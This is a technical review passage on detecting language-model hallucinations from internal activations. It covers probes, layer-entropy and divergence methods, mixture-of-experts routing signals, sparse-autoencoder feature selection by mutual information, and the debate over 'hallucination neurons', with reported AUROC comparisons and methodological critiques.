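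Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probe had an AUROC of 0.762 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, 0.776 on school mathematics problems and 0.700 on medical exam questions. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the AUROC on the medical questions was close to chance (0.514). The best layer varied with the model and the dataset. The median was layer 25 of 36 in the 8-billion-parameter model and layer 57 of 64 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Lee and colleagues found the best layers nearer the middle, and always using the middle layer lowered their AUROC by only 0.011.

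### SAPLMA and its successors

Probes that read hidden states largely go back to SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. SAPLMA takes the hidden state at the last token of a statement and passes it through a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on true and false statements about five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues reproduced SAPLMA in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025).

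With Llama-2-7B, SAPLMA classified 83% of statements correctly using hidden states from layer 16 of 32, and 71% using the last layer. Prompting a model to judge the statements gave 54 to 56% accuracy. Servedio and colleagues closely reproduced these figures but criticised the test data. Azaria and Mitchell made most of the false statements by putting a random wrong value into a template, producing sentences such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". A model would rarely write that, and its oddness is easier to detect than a plausible mistake.

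Azaria and Mitchell also tested SAPLMA on 245 statements that OPT-6.7B generated and people then checked. The AUROC was 0.759 at the last layer and 0.661 at the middle one. On the template statements, the best layer for this model was the 20th. A layer chosen using template statements may therefore be a poor choice for text the model generates itself.

Researchers still use SAPLMA, with adjustments. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge in training data shows up in a model's behaviour, tests every layer and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on held-out data. For multiple-choice questions, it scores each option with the probe and picks the one with the highest truth score. Other researchers often use logistic regression instead of the neural network, and most probes are now trained on answers the model wrote itself. Researchers have also changed where the probe reads, to before the answer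 or to every token within it.

### The line between two averages

Lee and colleagues studied how the hidden states of hallucinated answers differ from those of correct ones. They had Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B read existing correct and hallucinated answers instead of generating their own. The answers came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and two dialogue datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial.

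For each combination of model and dataset, they averaged the hidden states of each class and took the difference:

δ = μ(hallucinated) − μ(correct)

The vector δ points from one average to the other. Hallucinated answers lie 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations further along this direction than correct ones, so the two groups still overlap considerably. The direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance of the hidden states. The table shows how well logistic regression separated the classes using different parts of the hidden state, averaged over the nine combinations.

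| What the classifier could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along the line only | 0.834 |
| Position along the line and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Whole hidden state, no regularisation | 0.928 |
| Whole hidden state, strong regularisation | 0.952 |
| Whole hidden state with the line removed | 0.499 |

The other directions are worthless alone but raise the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952 when combined with the line. An invented example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate is 0 for correct answers and 1 for hallucinated ones, plus noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, and the noise blurs that difference. The second coordinate by itself has no information about the label, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise and separates the classes perfectly.

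The fall to 0.499 is also less informative than it looks, because a linear probe always needs a difference between the class averages. If both classes have the same average in the training data, the best-fitting logistic regression weights are all zero. The remaining directions could still contain a more complicated pattern that a linear probe can't detect.

Classifiers that could have used such a pattern provide better evidence against it. A neural network with 256 hidden units, reading the whole hidden state, came within 0.002 of regularised logistic regression in all nine combinations. Lee and colleagues built twelve more complex designs, none of which beat logistic regression, and SAPLMA's network scored 0.919. A linear method that estimates how the coordinates vary together, and shrinks those estimates to limit noise, reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.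 Most of the benefit beyond the line seems to come from cancelling noise, which a simple probe can do if its regularisation is strong enough.

Averaging the probes from the five best layers gave 0.954, barely more than the best single layer. In practice, averaging is useful because nobody has to know the best layer in advance.

These results are for supplied answers, and the geometry may differ when a model writes its own. Lee and colleagues tested this with 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated for TruthfulQA. The line they had found using supplied answers scored an AUROC of 0.477 on the generated ones, and it was almost at right angles to the line between the averages of the generated answers. Probes for generated text therefore have to be trained on it.

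More complex probes may also help more there. Mrykhin and Malykh insert a few trainable vectors into the model's input and train them together with the probe, keeping the model frozen. The vectors change the hidden states that the probe reads. This reliably raised the AUROC in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.027 to 0.113. The largest gain was for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, from 0.755 to 0.868. Their linear baseline used the default penalty that Lee and colleagues found too weak, so better regularisation might have achieved part of the gain.

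### Reading the risk before the answer

A probe can also read hidden states from the prompt alone, as *HALP* does for questions about images. If the probe predicts a high risk of hallucination, the system can look up a source or pass the question to a stronger model before generating anything. The training label is hard to define, because a model that samples its answers may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next.

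*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) trains a probe to predict the model's error rate on each question. The target is the share of wrong answers among ten sampled at a temperature of 1. If three are wrong, the target is 0.3, whereas a single greedy answer would give a label of 0 or 1. The share is an unbiased but rough estimate of the true error rate. When that rate is 0.3, the standard error is about 0.14.

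They also replace the usual average over the prompt's tokens with a weighted one. The probe learns a vector q and gives token j the weight

αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

so it can concentrate on the parts of a question that best predict errors. A logistic regression then reads the weighted average. The table gives the mean AUROC over five models of up to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

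| Dataset | Before: linear probe | Before: weighted tokens | Before: weighted tokens, error-rate target | After: weighted tokens, error-rate target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.629 | 0.749 | 0.780 | 0.823 |
| Natural Questions | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.729 | 0.733 |
| HotpotQA | 0.577 | 0.622 | 0.650 | 0.715 |

Weighting the tokens helped more than changing the target. Letting the probe read the answer as well as the prompt added 0.043 on SQuAD and 0.065 on HotpotQA, where a question requires several facts, but almost nothing on Natural Questions. A probe that reads only the prompt must give every answer to a question the same score, so it can identify risky questions but not which sampled answers are correct.

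Mrykhin and Malykh's results also suggest that much of the evidence of hallucination is present early. In eight of nine combinations, their probe with trainable vectors did better before the answer than their linear probe did after it. Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that intermediate layers were consistently among the most informative. A system could therefore estimate the risk before the network has finished processing the prompt.

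### Flagging invented entities as they appear

In a long answer, a user needs to know which details are wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score each token as the model writes it. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because entities have clear boundaries in the text, while a claim may spread over a whole sentence.

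To label the responses, Obeso and colleagues gave each one to Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. Claude marked the entities, searched for evidence and classified each entity as supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two categories as hallucinated. In an answer about the US Supreme Court case *Riley v. California*, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right case citation but the wrong date for a shooting, and it named a victim who appears in none of the sources.

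The labels contain many errors, so even a perfect probe would appear to make mistakes when tested against them. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a second check, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state about 95% of the way through the network. Some tokens in a wrong entity can be correct. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final digits are wrong. The training loss therefore starts by using every token's score and gradually shifts to the highest score within each entity. After the shift, a hallucinated entity needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a supported entity has to score low. The highest token score is also the entity's score at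 test time.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to the language model and trained together with the probe. The results below are AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test set | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.948 | 0.983 |
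| MATH, mathematical reasoning | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The training data included no medical or mathematical test prompts, and mathematical solutions don't usually contain invented names, so the probe seems to detect something broader than fabricated entities.

The probe with adapters still makes many errors on long answers. On LongFact, it catches 72% of hallucinated entities at a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. In an answer with 40 supported entities and 10 hallucinated ones, that is about four false alarms and three missed hallucinations.

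Adapters can also alter what the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, unrestricted adapters reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 70.9% to 63.4%, and a judging model preferred the altered model's responses to the original's only 35.9% of the time. Obeso and colleagues fixed this by penalising differences from the original next-token distributions. With the penalty, accuracy was 71.2% and the preference rate was 52.8%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.890.

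Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer as soon as any token's score exceeded a cutoff. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower cutoffs made the remaining answers more accurate, but cutoffs low enough to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also stopped about half of the correct answers. They consider that loss too large for practical use.

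### Two routes to a verdict

A probe's output for an answer might depend on how well the answer fits the question, or on the answer alone. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found both in tests on 12 models and four question-answering datasets.

Luo and colleagues first blocked attention to each question's essential tokens, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" In every layer up to the one the probe reads, they set all later tokens' attention to the essential tokens to zero, so that the content of those tokens could not reach the answer. The probe's prediction flipped for some answers, which they called question-anchored, and its output barely changed for the rest, which they called answer-anchored. Blocking random question tokens had little effect.

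This experiment can't establish two mechanisms by itself, because Luo and colleagues sorted the answers by how they responded to it. They ran two more tests on the same groups. In one, they took correctly answered questions and replaced the key tokens with those of another question, for instance a different state in place of South Carolina. The answer "Columbia" is then wrong, so a probe that compares the answer with the question should change its prediction. The prediction changed much more often for question-anchored answers. In the other test, they ran the answer through the model without the question. The probe's output changed substantially for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

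Question-anchored answers were also more often correct and tended to concern well-known people and things, while answer-anchored ones were more common for obscure subjects. One possible explanation is that when a model has no relevant fact to compare an answer with, the probe relies on features of the answer that often accompany errors, such as an unfamiliar name. It would then detect answers that are likely to be wrong, but it would have no evidence about the particular fact.

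A second probe predicted from the hidden state which group an answer belonged to, with an AUROC of 0.751 to 0.927 in three models. Luo and colleagues used this prediction to strengthen or weaken the attention from answer to question before the main probe read the hidden state. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the main probe's AUROC from 0.887 to 0.940 on PopQA and from 0.702 to 0.791 on Natural Questions. A simpler method that combined a separate probe for each group reached 0.921 on PopQA and 0.746 on Natural Questions.

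### Entropy inside each layer

The probes described so far read the hidden state at one layer or average predictions from a few layers. Other detectors track how the computation changes from layer to layer. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this with the logit lens, which treats an intermediate vector as if it were the final hidden state and converts it into a next-token distribution.

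TriLens applies the lens to three vectors in each layer: the attention contribution, the feed-forward contribution and the hidden state after both. It keeps only the entropy of each resulting distribution, so a model with 28 layers yields 84 numbers. A small neural network turns these into a score. The three entropies tend to fall together through the layers when the answer is correct, and to stay higher and fall less evenly when it is hallucinated.

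Yang and colleagues tested TriLens on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with four question-answering datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.909 over the 12 model-dataset combinations, against 0.767 for SAPLMA, which scored higher in only one. All three entropies contributed. A linear classifier averaged 0.814 with the hidden state's entropy alone and 0.878 with all three.

TriLens may have beaten a weak version of the ordinary probe, because the comparison did not include strongly regularised logistic regression on hidden states, which clearly outperformed SAPLMA in Lee and colleagues' tests. The results may also overstate how well TriLens detects errors in a model's own answers, because the models mostly read supplied ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that entropy rises when the network partly recalls the right token while the text contains a wrong one. That conflict may be weaker when the model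 chose the wrong token itself.

### Divergence between layers

Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, compare every layer with every other. They apply softmax to the coordinates of each layer's hidden state. The resulting numbers are not probabilities of words, but the conversion makes it possible to measure the difference between two layers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

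D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.53 bits from p to q and 0.74 bits from q to p. A model with 32 layers gives a map of 32 × 32 = 1,024 divergences, about a quarter of the number of values in one of its hidden states. A set of decision trees then uses the map to estimate whether the model's answer is correct.

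Badash and colleagues compared these maps with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the maps ranked errors slightly worse than the probes, with an AUPRC 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower. When the test questions came from a different dataset, the maps' AUPRC was 1.0 to 2.9 points higher. The maps' predicted probabilities were also closer to the true outcomes in both settings. The maps seem to discard some detail that helps only on questions from the training dataset.

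The maps also performed better than the probe when the model changed slightly. Badash and colleagues trained both detectors on Qwen3-14B at full precision and tested them on a version with weights compressed to 4 bits. The average AUPRC was 0.820 for the maps and 0.800 for the probe.

### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of a single one, and a router selects a few of them for each token. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) uses the router's selections in a detector called InnerExpert.

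InnerExpert uses a trained classifier to rate each token, combining signals from the model's router and experts with scores computed from hidden states and attention. Some of the router and expert signals describe a single token, such as the similarity of the selected experts' outputs and the entropy of the router's distribution, which is high when no expert stands out. Others describe how widely the model has used its experts since the answer began. One of these is the effective number of experts, 1 / Σᵢ uᵢ², where uᵢ is expert i's share of the use so far. It is 4 when four experts are used equally and near 1 when a single expert dominates.

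Fonseca and colleagues trained it on answers to news questions from 2024 and 2025, which the model GLM-5.1 had labelled, and tested it on questions from 2026 and on four other datasets. They used two models: OLMoE, which selects eight of 64 experts per token, and Gemma 4, which selects eight of 128. The table gives the average AUROC for whole answers.

| Signal | OLMoE-1B-7B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
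| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Similarity of expert outputs | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Effective number of experts | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Entropy of expert use | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| All signals, decision trees | 0.882 | 0.912 |

No routing signal works equally well in both models. In Gemma, hallucinated answers tend to have lower router entropy, so a fixed rule that treats high entropy as a sign of likely error would fail. For single tokens, the complete detector scored 0.736 on OLMoE and 0.753 on Gemma.

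Fonseca and colleagues tested each signal alone and then all of them together, so it is unclear how much accuracy routing adds to the hidden-state and attention scores. HaluNet, a trained detector that uses only hidden states and token probabilities, reached 0.851 on OLMoE and 0.901 on Gemma. InnerExpert scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher, but collecting and scoring its signals makes generation take about three times as long.

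## Choosing neurons and features by mutual information

A probe on a whole hidden state takes thousands of numbers as input, and it is hard to tell which of them indicate an error. To choose a few by mutual information, one uses labelled answers to estimate how many bits each activation feature provides, by itself, about whether an answer is hallucinated. The detector then uses only the features with the highest estimates.

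### How RAGLens works

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model answers from passages that a search has supplied. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced RAGLens, a detector of faithfulness errors in such answers. It works as follows:

1. Run the language model over the question, the passages and the finished answer, and record the hidden state of every answer token at one layer.
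2. Convert each hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite hidden states as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. For Llama-2-7B, the list has about 131,000 features, and 192 are active on each token.
3. Take each feature's highest value over the answer. The label applies to the whole answer, so each feature needs a single number per answer.
4. Divide the training answers into 50 bins by that number, with roughly equal counts, and estimate the feature's mutual information with the label.
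5. Keep the 1,000 features with the highest estimates.
6. Fit a generalized additive model to them.

With b for the bin and y for the label, the estimate in step 4 is

I = Σ_b Σ_y p(b, y) log₂ [ p(b, y) / (p(b) p(y)) ]

where each probability is a share of the training answers. With two bins instead of 50, this is the same calculation as for the flag that carried 0.19 bits. The additive model in step 6 then computes

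log-odds of hallucination = β₀ + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

Here zⱼ is the highest value of feature j, and each fⱼ is a curve fitted with small decision trees. Logistic regression would make every fⱼ a straight line, whereas the curves in RAGLens allow a feature to have no effect until it reaches a certain strength.

A feature's high rank doesn't show whether it indicates errors or correct answers, but the direction of its curve does. In Llama-3.1-8B, the curve rises for one selected feature that is active around unsupported numbers and dates, and falls for another that is active on prominent words taken from the source.

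Xiong and colleagues also checked whether such features respond to the source. In one summary, the model wrote that eligibility for a military medal began on January 1, 2021, although the article gave no year. A feature for unsupported numbers was strongly active there. Its activation dropped when the researchers added 2021 to the article, but stayed high when they added 2023 instead. They selected examples in which the feature was already active on a hallucination, so this doesn't show how often it responds correctly.

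*HalluSAE* (2026), another detector that uses sparse autoencoders, instead keeps features whose strongest activations all occur in hallucinated answers and whose activation differs markedly between hallucinated and factual ones. Mutual information gives more weight to how many answers a feature helps classify. With balanced labels, a feature that fires in 2% of hallucinated answers and never in correct ones carries about 0.010 bits. A feature that fires in 60% of hallucinated answers and 40% of correct ones carries 0.029 bits, so it would rank higher even though 40% of the answers it flags would be correct.

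### Accuracy, selection and transfer

The main comparison was with ReDeEP, an earlier detector for RAG. According to *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), ReDeEP combines a score from attention heads that copy from the source with a score from feed-forward layers that supply stored knowledge. The table gives AUROCs on RAGTruth and on Dolly, another set of human-labeled answers.

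| Detector | RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | Dolly, Llama-2-7B | RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | Dolly, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.857 |
| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| SAPLMA | 0.711 | 0.650 | 0.803 | 0.709 |

RAGLens leads throughout, though by only 0.015 over ReDeEP in the last column. Its advantage over a well-made ordinary probe is less clear. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting unsupported content, reports AUROCs for its best probes of 0.880 on RAGTruth's question answering, 0.853 on its descriptions of structured data and 0.828 on its summaries. RAGLens scored 0.884, 0.845 and 0.819 with Llama-2-7B. The setups differ, but the results are close enough that the main benefit of RAGLens may be that people can inspect its features. A 4-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned as a judge did better than the probes, at 0.918 to 0.935.

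Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, adapted RAGLens to score single tokens. Their own detector, which compares each token's hidden state with and without the retrieved documents, outperformed RAGLens on both datasets and all three models they tested. RAGLens was at some disadvantage because it was designed to score whole answers.

Xiong and colleagues tested the main steps of RAGLens separately with Llama-2-7B:

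| Features | Classifier | Summaries | Question answering | Structured data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, selected | Additive model | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.830 |
| Maximum, all features | Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| Maximum, selected | Logistic regression | 0.766 | 0.847 | 0.801 |
| Maximum, selected | Additive model | 0.819 | 0.884 | 0.845 |

Comparing the second and third rows shows the effect of ranking by mutual information. Selection raised the AUROC on two tasks and lowered it on the third, so its main effect was to make the detector smaller. The additive model's curves added 0.036 to 0.053 to the AUROC, and taking the maximum over the answer instead of the last token's value added 0.016 to 0.073.

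Another test reduced the number of features from 1,024 to one. Accuracy fell much more slowly when the researchers kept the highest-ranked features than when they kept random ones. But the random features came from the same 1,024, which mutual information had already selected, so the test supports the ranking within that group but doesn't compare the group with random features from the full 131,000. The researchers also ranked the coordinates of the hidden state directly. With many coordinates, this worked about as well as using the sparse features, but accuracy fell faster as they kept fewer. The autoencoder seems to concentrate the useful information in fewer values without adding to it.

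A detector trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.802 on AggreFact, a collection of summaries, and 0.764 on TofuEval, which contains summaries of meetings. A detector trained on AggreFact scored 0.833 on AggreFact but only 0.533 on RAGTruth. Within RAGTruth, a detector trained on summaries scored 0.825 on question answering, slightly more than on summaries, but 0.644 on structured data. A detector trained on structured data scored 0.539 on summaries. RAGTruth's mixture of tasks may explain why training on it transferred better than training on AggreFact.

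### The theorem on rare features

Taking a feature's maximum discards most of its values. Xiong and colleagues justify this with a theorem about features that rarely fire. Suppose that a feature fires on each token with probability p₁ in hallucinated answers and p₀ in correct ones, independently of the other tokens, and that its strength when it fires doesn't depend on the label. Let T be the number of tokens, π the share of answers that are hallucinated, p̄ the average of p₁ and p₀, and Δp the difference between them. If T × p̄ is much smaller than 1, the maximum and the label share about

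I ≈ π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2) × T(Δp)² / p̄ bits

Take balanced labels, answers of 20 tokens, and firing rates of 0.004 in hallucinated answers and 0.001 in correct ones. These rates are realistic, since 192 active features out of 131,000 give an average of about 0.0015. Then p̄ is 0.0025, Δp is 0.003 and T × p̄ is 0.05, and the calculation is

0.25 / 1.386 × (20 × 0.003² / 0.0025) ≈ 0.180 × 0.072 ≈ 0.013 bits

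The proof relies on a rare feature seldom firing twice in one answer, so nearly all the information is in whether it fires at all, which the maximum preserves. The probability of at least one firing is 1 − (1 − p)^T, which is 7.7% for hallucinated answers and 2.0% for correct ones. The mutual information computed directly from these percentages is 0.014 bits, close to the formula's value. A single token carries only about 0.00065 bits. In this range, the information grows in proportion to the length of the answer, which helps explain why the maximum did better than the last token.

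The approximation fails for long answers. At 1,000 tokens, the formula gives 0.65 bits for the same feature. But the feature would fire at least once in 98% of hallucinated answers and 63% of correct ones, so knowing whether it fired would provide only 0.17 bits about whether the answer was hallucinated. The proof also uses an expansion that works best when the two firing rates are similar. For a feature that never fires in correct answers, the formula is about 28% too low with balanced labels, however rare the feature is.

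The theorem also doesn't cover the most accurate version of the detector, in which Xiong and colleagues used feature values taken before the autoencoder sets most of them to zero. With Llama-3.2-1B, these values gave a balanced accuracy of 78.1% on RAGTruth and 68.7% on TofuEval, compared with 76.1% and 56.4% for the sparse values. The values from before that step aren't rare events, so their advantage must have another explanation.

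### An earlier ranking of hidden-state coordinates

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already used mutual information to select activations. They ran Llama-2-7B on 15 types of task, drawn from more than 700 datasets, and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each query, before the model answered. For dialogue, question answering and translation, they estimated each coordinate's mutual information with the label and plotted the eight highest-ranked coordinates. They call these coordinates neurons, although they are not units in a feed-forward block.

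The plots show differences between queries that led to hallucinations and queries that didn't, but Ji and colleagues report no accuracy for a detector restricted to those eight coordinates. Their main result, an average accuracy of 84.32% over the 15 tasks, comes from a separate small network that takes the whole vector as input. This result shows that the hidden state contains information about errors, but not that eight coordinates are enough to detect them.

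The labels may also have made the task easier. Ji and colleagues labeled answers using an automatic test of whether a reference text supports the answer, along with two other quality scores. An answer counted as good if it passed the test and was above the median on both scores, and as hallucinated if it failed the test and was below the median on both. These rules give no label to mixed cases, which are probably the hardest to classify.

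### Estimating mutual information from a limited sample

A real ranking has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of answers, and binned estimates are too high on average. Suppose a feature has no connection with the label. With few answers per bin, chance alone will put more hallucinated answers in some bins than in others, and the formula counts these differences as information. For two labels, N answers and B filled bins, the average excess is approximately

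(B − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 50 bins and 1,000 answers, this is 0.035 bits, more than twice the information in the rare feature above. If all 131,000 features were unrelated to the label and to one another, the highest estimate would be even higher, around 0.075 bits.

The excess can change the ranking because it differs between features. A feature that is zero in 95% of answers can't fill 50 bins, because all its zeros fall into one. It might fill four, which with 1,000 answers gives an excess of about 0.002 bits. A rare feature with 0.013 bits of real information would have an estimate of about 0.015 bits. A useless feature that is always active would have an estimate of about 0.035 bits, so the ranking would tend to put it first.

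More data reduces the problem. According to *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of detectors that read a second model's hidden states, RAGTruth contains close to 18,000 responses from six models. With 50 filled bins, the excess would be only 0.002 bits for 18,000 answers, but 0.012 bits for 3,000, which is roughly one model's share. That is almost as much as the rare feature carries. A real ranking uses somewhat fewer answers because researchers keep some for testing. For Dolly, Xiong and colleagues selected features on half of the test set and measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves. Testing on separate answers keeps the bias out of the AUROC, but useless features may still get into the detector.

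A simple check is to shuffle the labels many times and repeat the estimate each time. Any mutual information found with shuffled labels is due to chance, and one can subtract its average from the original estimate. Ji and colleagues avoided bins by using an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring samples, but this estimator is also noisy when there are few samples.

### What a one-by-one ranking misses

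Even with perfect estimates, the best individual features may not make the best set. Two features share an amount of information with the label Y that the chain rule splits into two parts:

I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B | A)

If B is an exact copy of A, the second term is zero, as it was for the probe that fired on the same answers as the flag. A weaker feature with independent information would add more to A, but B would rank higher if each feature were scored separately. RAGLens scores features this way, so its 1,000 features may include many near-copies.

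Features can also be informative together when neither is informative alone. Suppose two features each fire in half of all answers, and an answer is hallucinated exactly when one of them fires without the other. Each feature alone carries zero bits about hallucination, but together they identify every hallucination. Ranking features by their individual mutual information would discard both. It would also discard a coordinate that contains only noise but helps a probe cancel the noise in another coordinate, as seems to happen in ordinary hidden-state probes.

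Xiong and colleagues found that their additive model did better than a neural network and a more flexible set of decision trees, both of which can use combinations of features. This suggests that combinations of the selected features matter little. Combinations involving the removed features could still be useful, because the ranking removed any feature that is informative only together with others.

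Estimating the mutual information between the label and the entire hidden state is not a practical way to avoid both problems, because the hidden state has too many coordinates. Even with only two bins per coordinate, 20 coordinates give more than a million combinations, and a hidden state has about 4,000 coordinates. Almost every training answer would be the only one in its combination, so its label would look perfectly predictable. With balanced labels, the estimate would be close to 1 bit even if the labels were assigned by coin flip. Researchers can avoid this error by training a probe and testing its predictions on new answers, though this measures only the information that this kind of probe can use.

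### The dispute over hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, argue that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons are enough to predict hallucinations. They used sparse regression instead of mutual information, so their method considers all neurons together. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. GPT-4o marked the words that stated the answer. For each neuron j, they then measured its share of the feed-forward output at those words:

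contribution = length of (activation × output vector of j) / length of the whole feed-forward output

Gao and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer words in hallucinated answers from all other words. They used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets most weights to exactly zero. They call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. These made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons in the six models tested, with about nine in Llama-3.1-8B and 160 in Mistral-7B.

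On balanced sets of new TriviaQA answers, where guessing gives 50%, the selected neurons classified 70.1% to 83.6% of answers correctly, compared with 56.1% to 68.4% for the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons also did better than random ones on biomedical questions and, in five of six models, on questions about invented things. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on invented things was 43.1%.

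These results show that a tiny, well-chosen set of neurons can detect many hallucinations. Other neurons may carry the same information, though, since Gao and colleagues compared the selected neurons only with random sets of the same size.

Derogar Odolou and colleagues tested larger ones. They ranked neurons at the last token of the prompt, using 8,000 answers to questions from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. To score each neuron, they averaged the difference between its activation and its gate value, separately for hallucinated and correct answers, then multiplied the gap between the two averages by the length of the neuron's output vector. The table shows AUROCs for linear probes that read about 4,000 neurons, which is also the number of coordinates in the hidden state.

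| What the probe reads | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Final layer's hidden state | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

Random neurons did slightly better than the highest-ranked ones in all three models. A likely reason is that the highest-ranked neurons may carry largely the same information, while a random set is more varied. The lowest-ranked neurons were close to useless, so the signal isn't in every neuron.

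Selection did help with small sets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared sets of 4 to 256 selected neurons with random neurons from the same layers. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model and at every size, with the largest margin in the smallest sets. Sixteen of them outperformed a linear probe on the final hidden state. On TruthfulQA, the advantage lasted up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and there was none in Qwen. The ranking came from CounterFact, so some of the selected neurons are useful for more than one set of questions.

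Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found a similar pattern in three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked the neurons of one layer by how well each separated hallucinated from correct answers on its own. Neurons selected this way did better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets had caught up by about 300 neurons. In all four models, a probe on 500 random neurons did better than one on the whole layer. In BioMistral-7B, for example, the AUROC was 0.807 for the random neurons and 0.769 for the whole layer. The whole-layer probe may have fitted noise.

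This evidence is weaker than it looks because Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron-7B hallucinated on 4.7% of one dataset and 74.2% of another, so a probe could do well just by identifying which dataset a question came from, and a few hundred random neurons could easily be enough for that. The AUROC for Meditron was 0.796 on the pooled data but only 0.612 and 0.582 within the two datasets of medical exam questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC within those two datasets was much higher, at 0.859 and 0.785, but the comparison between random and selected neurons used the pooled data. This is less of a problem for the results from Derogar Odolou and colleagues, who tested each question-answering dataset separately.

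Vankadaru and colleagues also fitted an L1-penalised regression, which kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons of a single layer, or 15% to 27%, a far larger share than in *H-Neurons*. The number of neurons kept depends on the strength of the penalty, the scale of the inputs and the amount of training data, so neither figure is a count of the neurons that carry the signal. Gao and colleagues also chose their penalty partly to keep the model answering TriviaQA questions well with the selected neurons switched off, which favours small sets.

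In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the H-neuron method, with modifications, on two 4-billion-parameter models. The method selected between two and nine neurons in each test. For Gemma 3 4B, the selected neurons had an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ and 0.628 on Natural Questions. A few neurons can therefore detect hallucinations well, though not on every dataset.

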